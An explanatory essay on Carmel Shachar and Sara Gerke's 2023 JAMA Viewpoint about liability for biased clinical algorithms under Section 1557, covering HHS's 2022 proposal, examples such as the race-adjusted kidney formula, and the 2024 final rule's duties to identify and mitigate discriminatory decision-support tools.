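# Carmel Shachar and Sara Gerke on preventing bias in clinical practice algorithms

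## Section 1557 and the 2022 proposal on clinical algorithms

Carmel Shachar and Sara Gerke are legal scholars who work on health care and digital technology. The medical journal JAMA published their Viewpoint (a short opinion article), *Prevention of Bias and Discrimination in Clinical Practice Algorithms*, online on January 5, 2023, and later in print in volume 329, pages 283–284. In it, they supported the aim of a federal proposal to ban discrimination through the algorithms that guide medical decisions, but argued that the rule needed additions to keep liability for biased algorithms from falling disproportionately on health care professionals. At the time, Shachar was executive director of a health law center at Harvard Law School, where she now directs the Health Law and Policy Clinic. Gerke taught at Penn State Dickinson Law and has since moved to the University of Illinois College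 of Law.

### Whom Section 1557 binds

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, bars federally funded health programs from excluding people, denying them benefits or otherwise discriminating against them on certain grounds. It takes these grounds from four older civil rights laws rather than listing them itself (United States Code, 2010): race, color and national origin from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, sex from Title IX of the Education Amendments of 1972, age from the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, and disability from Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973. The Congressional Research Service (2022) describes Section 1557 and the four earlier laws as conditions on funding, which means that recipients agree not to discriminate when they accept federal money.

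The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) writes the regulations under Section 1557, and its Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces them. They bind every "covered entity," which HHS (2022) defined in the 2022 proposal as a recipient of federal financial assistance, HHS itself, or a body established under Title I of the Affordable Care Act, such as the exchanges where people buy insurance. The eCFR (2024), the government's online edition of its regulations, still has the same definition. The most important category is recipients, which includes hospitals, insurers, pharmacies, nursing homes and physicians' practices. It also includes "any person" who gets federal assistance directly or indirectly, so a doctor in solo practice can be a covered entity. A company that only sells software to hospitals does not obviously fit any of the three categories, so the rule on clinical algorithms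 may not apply to it.

The proposal would also have applied Section 1557 to more doctors. HHS had long held that payments under Medicare Part B, which covers doctors' services and outpatient care, did not count as federal financial assistance for civil rights purposes. It now proposed to count them. A practice whose only federal money came from Part B would then have to comply with Section 1557, including any requirements HHS adopted for algorithms.

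### How the government and patients enforce it

Congress adopted the four older laws' enforcement mechanisms as well as their prohibited grounds of discrimination. A patient who suspects discrimination can complain to OCR, which investigates and first tries to get the covered entity to comply voluntarily. If OCR finds discrimination, its director can order remedial action, including for people who have left the program or would have been in it but for the discrimination. HHS can also begin proceedings to suspend or terminate a recipient's federal funds, even if the recipient's only failing is refusing to give OCR the information it needs.

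Patients can also sue. HHS cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Cummings v. Premier Rehab Keller* as recognizing this private right of action. According to TechTarget's *More Guidance Needed to Curb Discrimination by Clinical Algorithm Use*, a news summary of the Viewpoint, Shachar and Gerke thought the penalties could be significant, including an OCR investigation, the loss of funds, and compensatory damages.

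OCR is using these powers, including outside patient care. In September 2026, HHS announced that OCR had found violations of Title VI and Section 1557 in admissions to Duke's medical school (HHS, 2026). The regulations treat the education of health professionals as a health program, so Section 1557 covers medical school admissions as well as patient care.

OCR began enforcing Section 1557 in 2010, six years before HHS issued any regulation under it, and the 2022 proposal cites federal trial courts that let patients sue under the statute alone. A hospital that discriminated through an algorithm was therefore arguably breaking the law even before the proposal. HHS presented the new provision as a way to make an existing prohibition explicit and put covered entities on notice.

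### What counts as a clinical algorithm

HHS issued Section 1557 regulations in 2016 and a much reduced version in 2020, neither of which dealt with algorithms. By July 2022, when HHS signed the new proposal, it had reason to address them because researchers had been publishing evidence that many tools in ordinary clinical use might discriminate. OCR had also received complaints during the COVID-19 pandemic about Crisis Standards of Care, the states' emergency plans for rationing treatment. Some of these plans contained scoring tools that appeared to screen out people with disabilities.

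HHS used the term "clinical algorithm" for tools that guide health care decisions, "from flowcharts and clinical guidelines to complex computer algorithms." The term covers a laminated card that a nurse uses to rank patients by urgency as well as a statistical model inside an electronic health record. HHS had insurers in mind as well as hospitals and doctors, and the uses it listed included screening, diagnosis, and the allocation of resources.

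This definition appears only in the preamble, the long explanation that an agency publishes with a rule. The proposed regulation has its own list of defined terms, and "clinical algorithm" is not on it. The edges of the term were accordingly soft, above all where artificial intelligence was concerned. "Complex computer algorithms" and "models" would seem to include machine learning, yet HHS asked the public whether it should extend the provision to artificial intelligence and machine learning, as if they lay outside it. Shachar and Gerke, in TechTarget's summary, took the proposal to be focused on tools that do not use AI. (In the final rule of 2024 HHS dropped the term for a broader one, "patient care decision support tool," and put the definition in the regulation itself.)

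### Two ways for a tool to go wrong

Shachar and Gerke trace the flaws in many clinical algorithms to bias that either is built into the tool's design by its developers or comes from its training data. The difference matters because a hospital would have to look for the two faults in different places.

In the cases that concerned HHS most, bias by design means that a protected trait is part of the patient information a tool uses to compute a result. Anyone who can see the list of inputs can spot this kind of problem. When the trait is race, the practice is called "race correction" or "race norming." HHS found it in tools for cardiology, obstetrics, urology, oncology and several other specialties. One of them estimated the risks of a vaginal birth for women who had previously had a cesarean. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* (Hernandez-Boussard, Siddique and colleagues, 2023)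 reports that while the calculator included race, women who identified as Black or Hispanic had half the odds of a recommendation for vaginal birth. Later evidence traced the difference in risk to chronic hypertension, which is more common in both groups, and a 2021 revision of the calculator replaced race with hypertension.

Faulty data are harder to see. The Viewpoint gives the examples of an algorithm for telling malignant moles from benign ones, which its developers trained mostly on patients with light skin, and a tool for diagnosing Alzheimer disease that misdiagnoses people with certain accents. Data can mislead even when they cover everyone. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues describe a well-known case from 2019, in which an algorithm selected patients for a care management program using their past use of health care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had used less care, largely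 because they had faced more obstacles to getting it, so they were less likely to get into the program even when they were sicker than white patients. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and finding the fault required comparing its recommendations with how ill the patients in each group were.

HHS acknowledged this second kind of bias in only one sentence, saying that discriminatory outcomes may arise from proxies for a protected trait or from mere correlation with one. That sentence matters for the Viewpoint's third example, a scheduling tool that encouraged clinics to double-book lower-income patients because they were more likely to miss appointments. Income is not a protected trait under Section 1557, so the tool becomes a civil rights problem only if the burden of double-booking falls along lines of race, disability or another protected trait.

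### The kidney formula

HHS's most detailed example is a formula for kidney function. Kidneys filter waste from the blood, and the glomerular filtration rate measures how fast they do it. Laboratories usually estimate this rate (the estimate is called "eGFR") from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. The higher the level, the lower the estimate. Observational studies had found higher creatinine levels in Black people than in white people. The formula's developers took this to mean that Black patients had better kidney function than white patients with the same creatinine level, so they added an adjustment. The person entering the data chose "black" or "non-black," and choosing "black" raised the estimate by 16 percent.

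Suppose a clinic refers patients to a kidney specialist when their eGFR falls below 30. Two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and without the race adjustment both would score 27. The white patient is referred. The Black patient's score is multiplied by 1.16, giving about 31, so that patient isn't referred until the unadjusted score falls below about 26, by which time the disease has progressed. The same calculation applies at every other threshold set by a clinic or transplant program, so the formula delayed specialist care, dialysis planning and places on the transplant list. This could happen without carelessness or ill will on anyone's part.

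HHS noted that Black Americans are about four times as likely as white Americans to have kidney failure, and that they make up more than 35 percent of people on dialysis but 13 percent of the population. These figures show that the adjustment withheld care from the group that needed it most, but they do not measure the harm it did, because kidney failure has many causes. HHS stated without qualification that the practice reduces the number of Black people on transplant lists. Hernandez-Boussard and colleagues are a little more careful. They write that the adjustment "may lead to" underdiagnosis, that Black patients are often diagnosed late, and that a late diagnosis makes a place on the list much less likely. They add that the original creatinine studies had not accounted for other explanations, such as diet.

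In September 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology replaced the formula with a calculation that omits race and relies on factors such as age, sex and cystatin C, another substance in the blood. Because the profession had already replaced the formula when HHS cited it as an example, HHS could urge covered entities to use the updated version. That version still uses age and sex, which are both protected under Section 1557, so HHS cannot have meant that using a protected trait as an input is unlawful in itself. HHS also noted that even race may be an appropriate variable when the purpose is to find and reduce disparities. The legal problem arises when a covered entity acts on the score and a Black patient fares worse than white patients whose kidney function is no worse.

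### Proposed § 92.210 and who answers for what

Proposed § 92.210 was a single sentence providing that a covered entity "must not discriminate" on any of the six protected grounds "through the use of clinical algorithms in its decision-making." It did not list forbidden tools or require a particular procedure. HHS said in the preamble that its intent was "not to prohibit or hinder the use of clinical algorithms."

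Under the proposal, covered entities are not liable for algorithms they did not develop, but they may be liable for decisions they make in reliance on them. HHS recognized that individual providers are unlikely to have designed the tools they use and that a covered entity may not know that a tool discriminates. Even so, an entity that had no part in designing an algorithm and does not know how it works would still have to make sure that its own actions did not result in discrimination. In the kidney case, a hospital would not be liable for the existence of the race adjustment, but it might well be liable for not referring its Black patient. Shachar and Gerke object to this division of liability.

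Sometimes a covered entity would have to adapt a tool to the patient. The Glasgow Coma Scale, which some crisis plans used to estimate who was likely to die, scores whether a patient speaks comprehensibly and moves on command. A person with cerebral palsy may score poorly on both for reasons unrelated to short-term survival. HHS wrote that clinicians must exclude symptoms of such disabilities from the score when they use it to prioritize patients for treatment. A covered entity would not have to make modifications that would fundamentally alter its health program.

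In its main advice on everyday use, HHS "strongly cautions" covered entities against relying too heavily on an algorithm, for instance by substituting it for a provider's own judgment, which should always rest on the particular patient's needs and medical history. Overreliance would not itself be a violation, but in HHS's view it raises the risk of one, because a clinician who defers to the score passes on any bias in it. The advice assumes that a clinician can tell when a score is off. That was at least possible with the kidney formula, because the adjustment was visible. With the care management algorithm, it is hard to say what a doctor looking at one patient's score could have noticed.

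HHS also suggested precautions such as written policies on the use of algorithms, monitoring of their effects, and staff training. For more detail, it referred to a framework from the American Medical Association. Under that framework, providers should ask whether a tool's makers have validated it for the use in question and tested it in different populations, and should stop using a tool they do not adequately understand. All of this was optional. If OCR received a complaint, it would examine the facts, including which decisions the entity had based on the algorithm and what it had done to keep them from being discriminatory. HHS did not say how much weight precautions would carry, or whether any set of them would be enough.

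HHS put that question to the public instead, with comments due by October 3, 2022, three months before the Viewpoint appeared. Besides the scope of the provision, it asked which algorithms covered entities were using, when variables based on protected traits are useful, and whether transparency mechanisms, reporting requirements or impact assessments would help. It also asked whether the rule should spell out the steps covered entities must take against discriminatory outcomes, and what defenses should be available to an entity whose use of an algorithm had resulted in discrimination.

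## Shachar and Gerke's argument about who bears the liability

Shachar and Gerke thought doctors' growing use of clinical algorithms might justify extending Section 1557 to cover them, but they objected to where the proposal put the risk. This account of their reasoning rests on the Viewpoint's abstract and on the summary by TechTarget:

1. Many clinical algorithms are biased, either by design or because of the data their developers used.
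2. Under proposed § 92.210, covered entities answer for the decisions they base on an algorithm, even if someone else built it.
3. Most users cannot find the bias, because an algorithm's workings are hard to understand and checking them takes a knowledge of data science and computer science.
4. Only the largest health systems have that expertise.
5. Smaller organizations must therefore accept a higher risk of liability or give up the tools.

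Shachar and Gerke concluded that putting all the liability on health care professionals would hold back innovation and reinforce existing inequities. "All" is close to accurate under Section 1557, since a company that only sells software probably isn't a covered entity. It is much less certain that users are as helpless as the argument requires.

### Three biased tools and who could have caught them

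In *The Perceived Roles of AI in Clinical Practice*, a survey of 941 academic physicians, 62 percent were concerned that AI would replicate human biases. Physicians who share this concern may still be unable to spot bias in a particular product, and the Viewpoint's three examples vary a good deal in how easily a user could do so.

The Alzheimer tool's errors depend on the patient's accent, which is often linked to national origin, so a clinic that acted on a wrong diagnosis could face a discrimination complaint. A neurologist who has just spent an hour talking with the patient might well distrust the result, but a family doctor who uses the tool because the nearest neurologist is three hours away has less basis for questioning it.

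The doctor's position is worse with the mole classifier. The classifier may miss more cancers on dark skin, but a doctor sees one result at a time and learns that a negative result was wrong only if the cancer is found later. Even then, a single missed melanoma looks like an error any test could make. Finding the pattern requires comparing error rates by skin tone across many patients whose true diagnoses are known. A practice with few dark-skinned patients may never have enough cases to do this, but the developer can check who was in the training data.

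The scheduling tool's predictions about lower-income patients may be accurate on average, but a patient who does turn up still finds someone else booked in the same slot. The clinic can notice this without expertise in computer science because it has the appointment records, and it decides whether to double-book. HHS listed "health care operations" among the uses of clinical algorithms, so the proposal probably covered such a tool. If the burden fell along racial lines, holding the clinic responsible would seem fair.

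### Whether the proposal left out AI

According to TechTarget, Shachar and Gerke thought the proposal focused on tools without AI, and saw this as a sign that HHS understood how hard the more complicated tools are to use responsibly. But their abstract calls the Alzheimer tool a machine learning tool, and the mole classifier also learned from data. If proposed § 92.210 had left such tools out, it could not have made doctors liable for using them.

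The full text of HHS's proposal, *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs and Activities* (2022), gives some support to their reading. In it, HHS asked the public about adding AI and described the "augmented intelligence systems" in the American Medical Association (AMA) framework as "different in scope from clinical algorithm tools." The examples HHS discussed in detail, such as the kidney formula and the crisis scores, are fixed formulas.

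However, HHS's definition was broad enough to cover AI, and its list of promising practices for reducing bias included guidance on machine learning from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Radiologists thought the proposal concerned them, and their professional body titled its account of its comments *ACR Provides Input for HHS Proposal Regarding Nondiscrimination During AI Use* (American College of Radiology, 2022). The law firm Manatt, in *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI*, describes the later inclusion of AI as a clarification. "Focused on" is therefore a fair description of HHS's examples, but the proposal did not exclude AI. HHS also did not give the complexity of AI as a reason for any such limit when it discussed § 92.210.

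### The clinician or the institution

TechTarget's summary uses "covered entities", "clinicians" and "health care professionals" interchangeably. When a doctor is on a hospital's staff, the covered entity is usually the hospital, because it receives the federal money and has to comply. HHS cites a 2021 case in which a 22-year-old biracial man with kidney disease sued the hospital under Title VI and Section 1557. He sued over the race adjustment in the kidney formula, which had made him ineligible for a transplant.

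The proposal would also have required covered entities with 15 or more employees to appoint a Section 1557 coordinator, and the precautions HHS suggested for algorithms, such as monitoring their effects, are jobs for an organization. A hospital doctor would not have had to audit software personally, which somewhat weakens the concern that clinicians would have to become data scientists.

The argument fits small practices better, because doctors who own their practice are in effect the institution. A practice with six employees would not have needed a coordinator, but it would still have had to comply with § 92.210, and it has no compliance office or statistician. The proposed change on Medicare Part B would have brought more such practices under the rule.

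Users can be held liable for tools they buy outside medicine too. HHS pointed to 2022 guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which says an employer may be liable for a hiring tool that discriminates against people with disabilities even if another company designed or runs it. The comparison supports HHS only partly, because an employer who drops a hiring tool can go back to reading applications, while a doctor who drops a good diagnostic tool may miss diseases.

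### Whether users can find the bias

The experiment in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* supports Shachar and Gerke's doubts about clinicians. The researchers recruited 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts online and asked them whether to call for medical or police help in mental health crises. Without AI advice, neither group's decisions were biased. When a biased algorithm made recommendations, both groups chose the police more often for African American or Muslim men, so clinical training gave no reliable protection. The effect disappeared when the system presented its advice as a descriptive flag rather than a recommendation, a design choice that developers usually make. Participants made these decisions on a website, without real patients, but the results cast doubt on HHS's advice to treat an algorithm as a supplement to clinical judgment,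 because many clinicians evidently didn't overrule the biased recommendations even though they were free to.

Clinical staff do sometimes catch a fault. In *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a UK interview study, a biomedical scientist recalled discovering that an AI tool was under-reading certain cell abnormalities in minority populations, after which the staff double-checked everything. This is one person's recollection, from a setting where staff could check the tool's reading themselves.

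Shachar and Gerke attribute the difficulty to the hidden workings of algorithms, but a tool whose workings are public can also have a bias that is hard to detect. Hospitals' crisis plans often relied on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, which scores how well a patient's organs are working. A higher score means a higher expected risk of death and, under many plans, a lower priority for treatment. Anyone can read the scoring rules, yet HHS cited emerging research that this and similar scores frequently overestimate Black patients' risk of death. A doctor at the bedside could not have seen that. Researchers found it by comparing predictions with outcomes across many patients, which takes data and statistical skill more than an understanding of code.

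An institution can do such comparisons, at least in principle. After HHS published its proposal, Cary, Zink and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms*, looked for methods that covered entities might use to comply. They screened more than 11,000 publications from 2011 to 2022 and kept 109. Many of the technical methods they found belong to the developer's stage of the work: collecting data from a more representative group of patients, choosing a better outcome to predict, giving some patients' records more weight, or training the model to make similar errors across racial groups. A hospital that buys a finished product can rarely do any of this. It can monitor the results, recalibrate the scores, or change the cut-off at which a score triggers treatment. It can also set up a committee to decide which tools to use. (Different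 cut-offs for different racial groups would make race part of the decision again, which might worry the hospital's lawyers.)

Cary and colleagues concluded that health professionals have a broad range of methods for reducing bias and that HHS was right to revise the rule. That counts against the idea that users are helpless, but their findings make the range look less impressive. Nearly all of the 45 applications and tools they reviewed addressed bias before deployment, and only one article described a method that had been used in clinical practice. Only seven articles compared methods for reducing racial and ethnic bias. The review also excluded rule-based algorithms, so it offers little help with the flowcharts and simple scores that HHS also wanted to cover.

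*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analyzed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Among those that used predictive models, 52.9 percent said they had checked most or all of them for bias using their own data. About a third did not check most of their models for accuracy or bias, or monitor them after deployment. Since only 11.5 percent of US hospitals have 400 beds or more, many smaller ones must be doing these checks too. This doesn't quite refute Shachar and Gerke, who wrote about the largest health systems, because more than two thirds of hospitals belong to a multihospital system that may do the checks for them. An earlier survey found less local evaluation at independent hospitals. The answers are self-reported and don't show how thorough the checks were, and the survey did not cover doctors' practices.

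### What a buyer can get from a vendor

A hospital that cannot inspect an algorithm can still ask the seller for evidence. Most hospitals have to do this because they buy their tools. Everson and colleagues report that in the 2024 survey, 78 percent of the hospitals using predictive models had models from their electronic health record vendor, and about half used models from other outside developers.

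A large health system has the bargaining power to refuse to sign until the vendor shows how well the tool works for patients of different races and ages, while a practice with five doctors gets a standard license and whatever models come with its record software. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems* reports that the AMA has since published a toolkit that covers vendor evaluation and includes sample forms, but describes it as being for health systems. Trade secrecy need not prevent vendors from giving buyers evidence of quality. The AMA framework, Crigger, Reinbold and colleagues' *Trustworthy Augmented Intelligence in Health Care* (2022), describes a European proposal for certificates that would attest to the quality of a developer's data without disclosing the data or the algorithm.

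Liability for users might help here. Section 1557 hardly reaches vendors, but a hospital that could lose federal funds has a strong reason to demand evidence from them. Once a vendor has tested its product for one big customer, it can give the same results to a small practice at almost no cost. Shachar and Gerke's argument, at least in summary, leaves out this indirect pressure. This pressure would work slowly, though, and the small practice would carry the risk in the meantime.

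### Giving up the tools

If a small practice can neither check a tool nor get answers from the vendor, it faces the choice Shachar and Gerke describe. The AMA framework even recommends giving up a tool the practice does not understand. Whether that harms equity depends on the tool. Patients of a rural clinic lose something if it gives up an accurate classifier, but dark-skinned patients may lose very little if it gives up one that doesn't work on them. The harm comes when a clinic drops both because it can't tell them apart.

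Physicians have not generally cut back on these tools. AMA surveys found that nearly 70 percent of physicians used AI in 2024, up from 38 percent, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*. This doesn't rule out a chilling effect on particular tools or small practices, since use might have grown even faster without the threat of liability.

A second JAMA Viewpoint on the same proposal, published that month, also predicted a chilling effect, but for a different reason. According to HealthITAnalytics' *More Legal Clarification Needed For Clinical Algorithm Development, Use*, it argued that HHS had never defined illegal discrimination by algorithm and risked confusing "differential" care with "discriminatory" care. Differential care accounts for how symptoms, risk and prognosis vary with patients' characteristics, which is a normal part of evidence-based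 medicine. On this view, proving discrimination should require both a difference in care and a judgment that the difference undermines fairness.

The second Viewpoint predicted that the most cautious health systems would drop every algorithm that used a protected trait. It expected most others to add a disclaimer that the output does not replace clinical judgment, which would make decisions less transparent and do little about disparities. The second prediction is more awkward for HHS, because its own warning against overreliance comes close to encouraging such disclaimers.

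Shachar and Gerke's Viewpoint called for HHS to add protections and for the FDA to do more. According to HealthITAnalytics, the second Viewpoint urged HHS not to regulate algorithms under Section 1557 until there was more agreement on when differential care becomes unlawful, and to spell out the available defenses. It also asked the FDA to hold back from enforcement against interpretable algorithms for conditions that are neither life-threatening nor urgent. If HHS had waited, hospitals would still have faced legal risk under Section 1557, which already applied to them, but with less guidance.

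### A safe harbor for clinicians

Shachar and Gerke's first remedy was a safe harbor that would protect clinicians from liability under § 92.210 if they could prove they had followed specified policies and recommendations, such as the AMA framework. If a patient complained that a biased score had delayed their treatment, the clinician would produce records showing, for example, that the tool had been validated for this use and tested in different populations, and that there was a protocol for correcting bias. Adequate records would protect the clinician even if the score had in fact put the patient at a disadvantage. The safe harbor would have given clinicians a good reason to take precautions that were optional under the proposed rule.

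But Shachar and Gerke also said that most clinicians outside the largest health systems cannot follow the AMA framework. If so, a safe harbor based on the framework would mainly protect the organizations that need it least. A small practice would need a shorter list of requirements, perhaps one that let it rely on a vendor's test results.

It is also unclear which steps any list should include. Crigger and colleagues acknowledge that developers still struggle to define fairness mathematically and to decide how much accuracy to trade for it. Cary and colleagues found no single set of methods that HHS could require to eliminate bias. A clinician who followed every step would show diligence, but the patient might still suffer discrimination.

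That patient might then have nobody to hold responsible under Section 1557, since the law probably doesn't cover the developer and the safe harbor would protect the clinician. If the safe harbor covered only individual professionals, a hospital patient could still pursue the hospital, but a patient of a solo practice could not. HHS later declined a request for a related safe harbor, covering tools used within their intended purpose, because it would lead to "finger pointing," according to the National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*. The law professor Sharona Hoffman and the computer scientist Andy Podgurski proposed expanding liability by having Congress let patients sue manufacturers or providers directly over discrimination by algorithm, as Case Western Reserve University (2023) reported. This would close the gap but require an act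 of Congress, whereas HHS could write a safe harbor into its own rule.

Even then, the protection might be weaker than it looks, because patients' right to sue comes from the statute, and a court might decide that it need not follow an exception in the regulation.

### Standards from the FDA

The second remedy was for HHS to work with the FDA, which regulates medical devices, to develop standards for assessing software for bias, so that users would know what a proper check involved. The FDA would also set standards for developers of AI and machine learning tools, so that they would know what to include in the applications they submit before selling a device. For the mole classifier, the FDA could expect accuracy figures for each skin tone. The developer would run the test once, with data that no clinic has, and every buyer would benefit. This remedy does more for small practices than the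 first, because it deals with the bias before they see the tool.

Its main weakness is its limited reach because, as Crigger and colleagues point out, the FDA has authority only over AI tools that meet the definition of a medical device. A scheduling tool probably doesn't, and neither does a paper flowchart, although HHS's term "clinical algorithm" was broad enough to cover both. Many of the tools that could make a clinic liable under § 92.210 would never go through FDA review.

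Testing before sale also cannot show how a tool will perform in a particular hospital. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* tested existing models that predict which patients will soon return to the hospital, using data from Maryland and Florida. The unmodified model from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services performed poorly in both states. Retraining it on local data made it more accurate and reduced the bias between groups, but the results still varied widely between hospitals.

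## What the 2024 final rule requires

The HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) published the final Section 1557 rule on May 6, 2024. Commenters had objected, much as Shachar and Gerke did, that covered entities don't design most of the algorithms they use, can't audit them all, and shouldn't be liable for discrimination they are unaware of. OCR kept the proposed ban and added two specific duties for covered entities.

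Paragraph (a) of final § 92.210 repeats the proposed sentence but renames the tools. A covered entity must not discriminate on any of the six protected grounds through its use of "patient care decision support tools." This general ban has applied since the rule took effect on July 5, 2024.

Paragraph (b) creates "an ongoing duty to make reasonable efforts to identify" the tools in use whose input variables or factors measure race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability, so a single inventory is not enough. Paragraph (c) then requires reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination from each tool identified.

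OCR gave covered entities until May 1, 2025, 300 days after July 5, 2024, to comply with these two duties. *Section 1557 Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, a guide by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, gives the same deadline for training staff in civil rights policies. The firm advises covered entities to document their efforts, such as by completing a checklist for each tool they assess.

### Bias that is not in the list of inputs

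The duty to mitigate depends on the duty to identify, and the race-adjusted kidney formula clearly falls under both. It is less clear whether the 2019 care management algorithm does, because race was not one of its inputs. When commenters raised this kind of algorithm, OCR replied that Section 1557 prohibits discrimination by proxy. But it said covered entities need not identify every tool that measures a protected trait indirectly, because there are too many possible indirect measures. It advised caution with tools already known to use such measures.

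The limit is sensible. Postal code, income, language and type of insurance can all stand in for race, and a duty to find every proxy would take in a large share of a hospital's software. But it means that the two new duties mainly address bias that a user can see in a list of inputs, while Shachar and Gerke's argument was about bias that users can't see. For hidden bias a covered entity still faces the general ban, and the regulation doesn't tell it which precautions would be enough. (How far the general ban covers unintended effects is a separate legal question.)

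Many medical tools ask for the patient's age, which is a protected trait. Read literally, paragraph (c) requires a covered entity to mitigate the risk of any discrimination from such a tool, including racial discrimination. Whether the duty covers a tool with a hidden racial bias could therefore depend on whether the tool asks for age. OCR's explanation suggests a narrower reading, in which the effort required depends on the variable. OCR called race "highly suspect" as an input, but wrote that for age it may be enough to show that the variable is clinically justified and doesn't lead to discrimination.

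### Which tools count

The regulation defines a patient care decision support tool as "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that a covered entity uses to support clinical decision-making in its health programs or activities. Some commenters asked OCR to limit the provision to flowcharts and simple algorithms, partly to reduce liability. OCR refused and confirmed that the provision covers AI, which the proposal had left unclear.

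The term also covers paper triage charts, calculators, diagnostic software, and the tools insurers use to decide whether a treatment is medically necessary or needs advance approval. OCR pointed to a tool that private Medicare plans had used to deny claims for rehabilitation without considering patients' individual circumstances.

Section 92.210 does not cover tools unrelated to clinical decisions affecting patient care. OCR's examples include software for billing, medical coding, fraud detection, supplies, staffing and patient scheduling. OCR asked the public whether a later rule should extend the provision to such tools.

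### How OCR judges reasonable efforts

OCR said it would judge each case on its facts. In deciding whether a covered entity has made reasonable efforts to identify its tools, it may consider, among other things:

- the entity's size and resources;
- whether it used the tool as the developer intended and regulators approved, or adapted it;
- whether the developer told it about the potential for discrimination, or it found a protected trait among the inputs itself;
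- whether it has a process for evaluating tools, such as asking developers, reading medical journals, consulting professional associations or analyzing complaints.

Covered entities don't have to obtain a tool's training data or similar details. But if a covered entity has reason to believe that a tool uses a protected trait, or knows or should know that it could discriminate, OCR expects it to check public sources or ask the developer. Information from the developer can count for or against a covered entity, and a hospital that has received a warning would have difficulty claiming it didn't know about the risk.

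The phrase "should know" could cover a lot. OCR listed places where a covered entity might learn of a problem, including the 2022 proposal, government advisories, journals, professional associations and the news. Its main example is the pulse oximeter, a fingertip device that estimates blood oxygen. One study found that the device more often overestimated oxygen levels in patients from minority racial and ethnic groups, and that doctors were slower to recognize that Black patients with COVID-19 needed treatment. The FDA issued a safety communication, and news outlets covered the research.

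In effect, OCR expects users to learn about bias from people who can detect it. Users don't need a data scientist to read a specialty society's bulletin, so this addresses much of Shachar and Gerke's concern about expertise. But it works only if somebody has studied the tool, so it doesn't help a practice that buys a new product nobody outside the company has tested.

OCR let covered entities choose how to mitigate the risk of bias. Commenters had proposed mandatory written policies for algorithms, staff training in their use, and annual reports to OCR. OCR agreed that many of the suggestions were good practice but declined to require any specific measure, and it acknowledged that nobody can always eliminate the risk. A hospital still using the race-adjusted kidney formula could switch to the version without race. OCR also mentioned protocols for staff who use the old formula, so the rule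 does not ban it outright.

Enforcement may depend heavily on OCR's own initiative. Many commenters wanted covered entities to tell patients which tools they use and what data went into them, because patients would otherwise not know that a violation had occurred. OCR declined to require this, saying that it would be costly, that tools change often, and that developers may not share such information even with hospitals. It promised to conduct compliance reviews as well as investigate complaints. It also said it would consider whether an employer had pressured clinicians to follow an algorithm against their own judgment, which should help hold the institution responsible.

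### One calculator in a hospital and a small practice

Suppose a 600-bed hospital and a four-doctor practice use the same calculator to estimate a patient's risk of heart failure from age, sex, race and blood pressure. Both refer patients to a cardiologist when the score reaches 10 percent. A white patient scores 12 percent and gets a referral, but a Black patient with the same age, sex and blood pressure scores 9 percent and doesn't.

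Three of the inputs are protected traits, so both organizations have to identify the calculator and mitigate the risk, but OCR would expect more of the hospital. OCR gives the example of a large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer, which would likely have to make greater efforts than a smaller provider without them. The hospital should probably have a list of its tools and an explanation from the vendor of why race is in the formula. It could also check, by race, whether the patients it did not refer went on to develop heart failure. If the hospital had raised the referral threshold to 15 percent against the developer's instructions, OCR could count that against it.

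The practice can start with the form, which asks for race. It can then look up the calculator in a free online database that OCR cites. The database's compilers found 39 risk calculators that use race, along with laboratory tests and drug recommendations that do. If the practice's specialty society recommends a version without race, the practice can switch to it. If there isn't one, it can tell its doctors not to let the score alone decide a referral. For a practice with four doctors, an afternoon's work and a page of notes might well be reasonable, although OCR did not say so. The practice would also need written civil rights policies and staff training, which the rule requires of covered entities of every size.

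Suppose the developer removes race from the formula, but the calculator remains less accurate for Black patients because the developer built it mostly from white patients' records. The hospital might discover this from its own data, but the practice has too few patients. The practice could reasonably conclude that age and sex are in the formula for good clinical reasons and stop looking. If a Black patient then missed a referral and complained, the practice could argue that it had done what was reasonable for its size. That argument should help, because OCR says its investigations would focus on such efforts, but the regulation does not make reasonable efforts a complete defense to the general ban.

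### The Viewpoint's three tools under the two duties

None of the Viewpoint's three tools, as described, takes a protected trait as a separate input.

The mole classifier's input is a photograph that shows the patient's skin color. Color is a protected trait, so a lawyer could argue that the input "measures" it. OCR did not discuss images. The more natural reading is that a picture of a mole reveals skin color only indirectly, so the practice would have no duty to identify the classifier. The general ban still applies, and once researchers have published evidence that the classifier misses cancers on dark skin, a practice that uses it should at least ask the developer for its error rates by skin tone.

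The final rule's definition of national origin includes the linguistic characteristics of a national origin group, which makes it easier to treat the Alzheimer tool's errors with certain accents as a civil rights problem. But a tool that processes speech does not necessarily measure where the speaker comes from, so the duty to identify may not apply on that basis. The duty does apply if the tool also uses the patient's age as an input, which it may well do because Alzheimer's is a disease of old age.

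The scheduling tool is outside § 92.210 unless the clinic's scheduling is tied to clinical decisions. The 2022 proposal was broader and probably covered such a tool. In its request for further comment, OCR mentioned research suggesting that scheduling tools can lead to rushed and inadequate care for patients of lower socioeconomic status. A clinic whose double-booking fell disproportionately on Black patients might still have to answer under Section 1557 itself, but it would have no specific duty to examine the software, even though it could easily see the effects in its own appointment book.

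### How HHS answered the calls for shared responsibility

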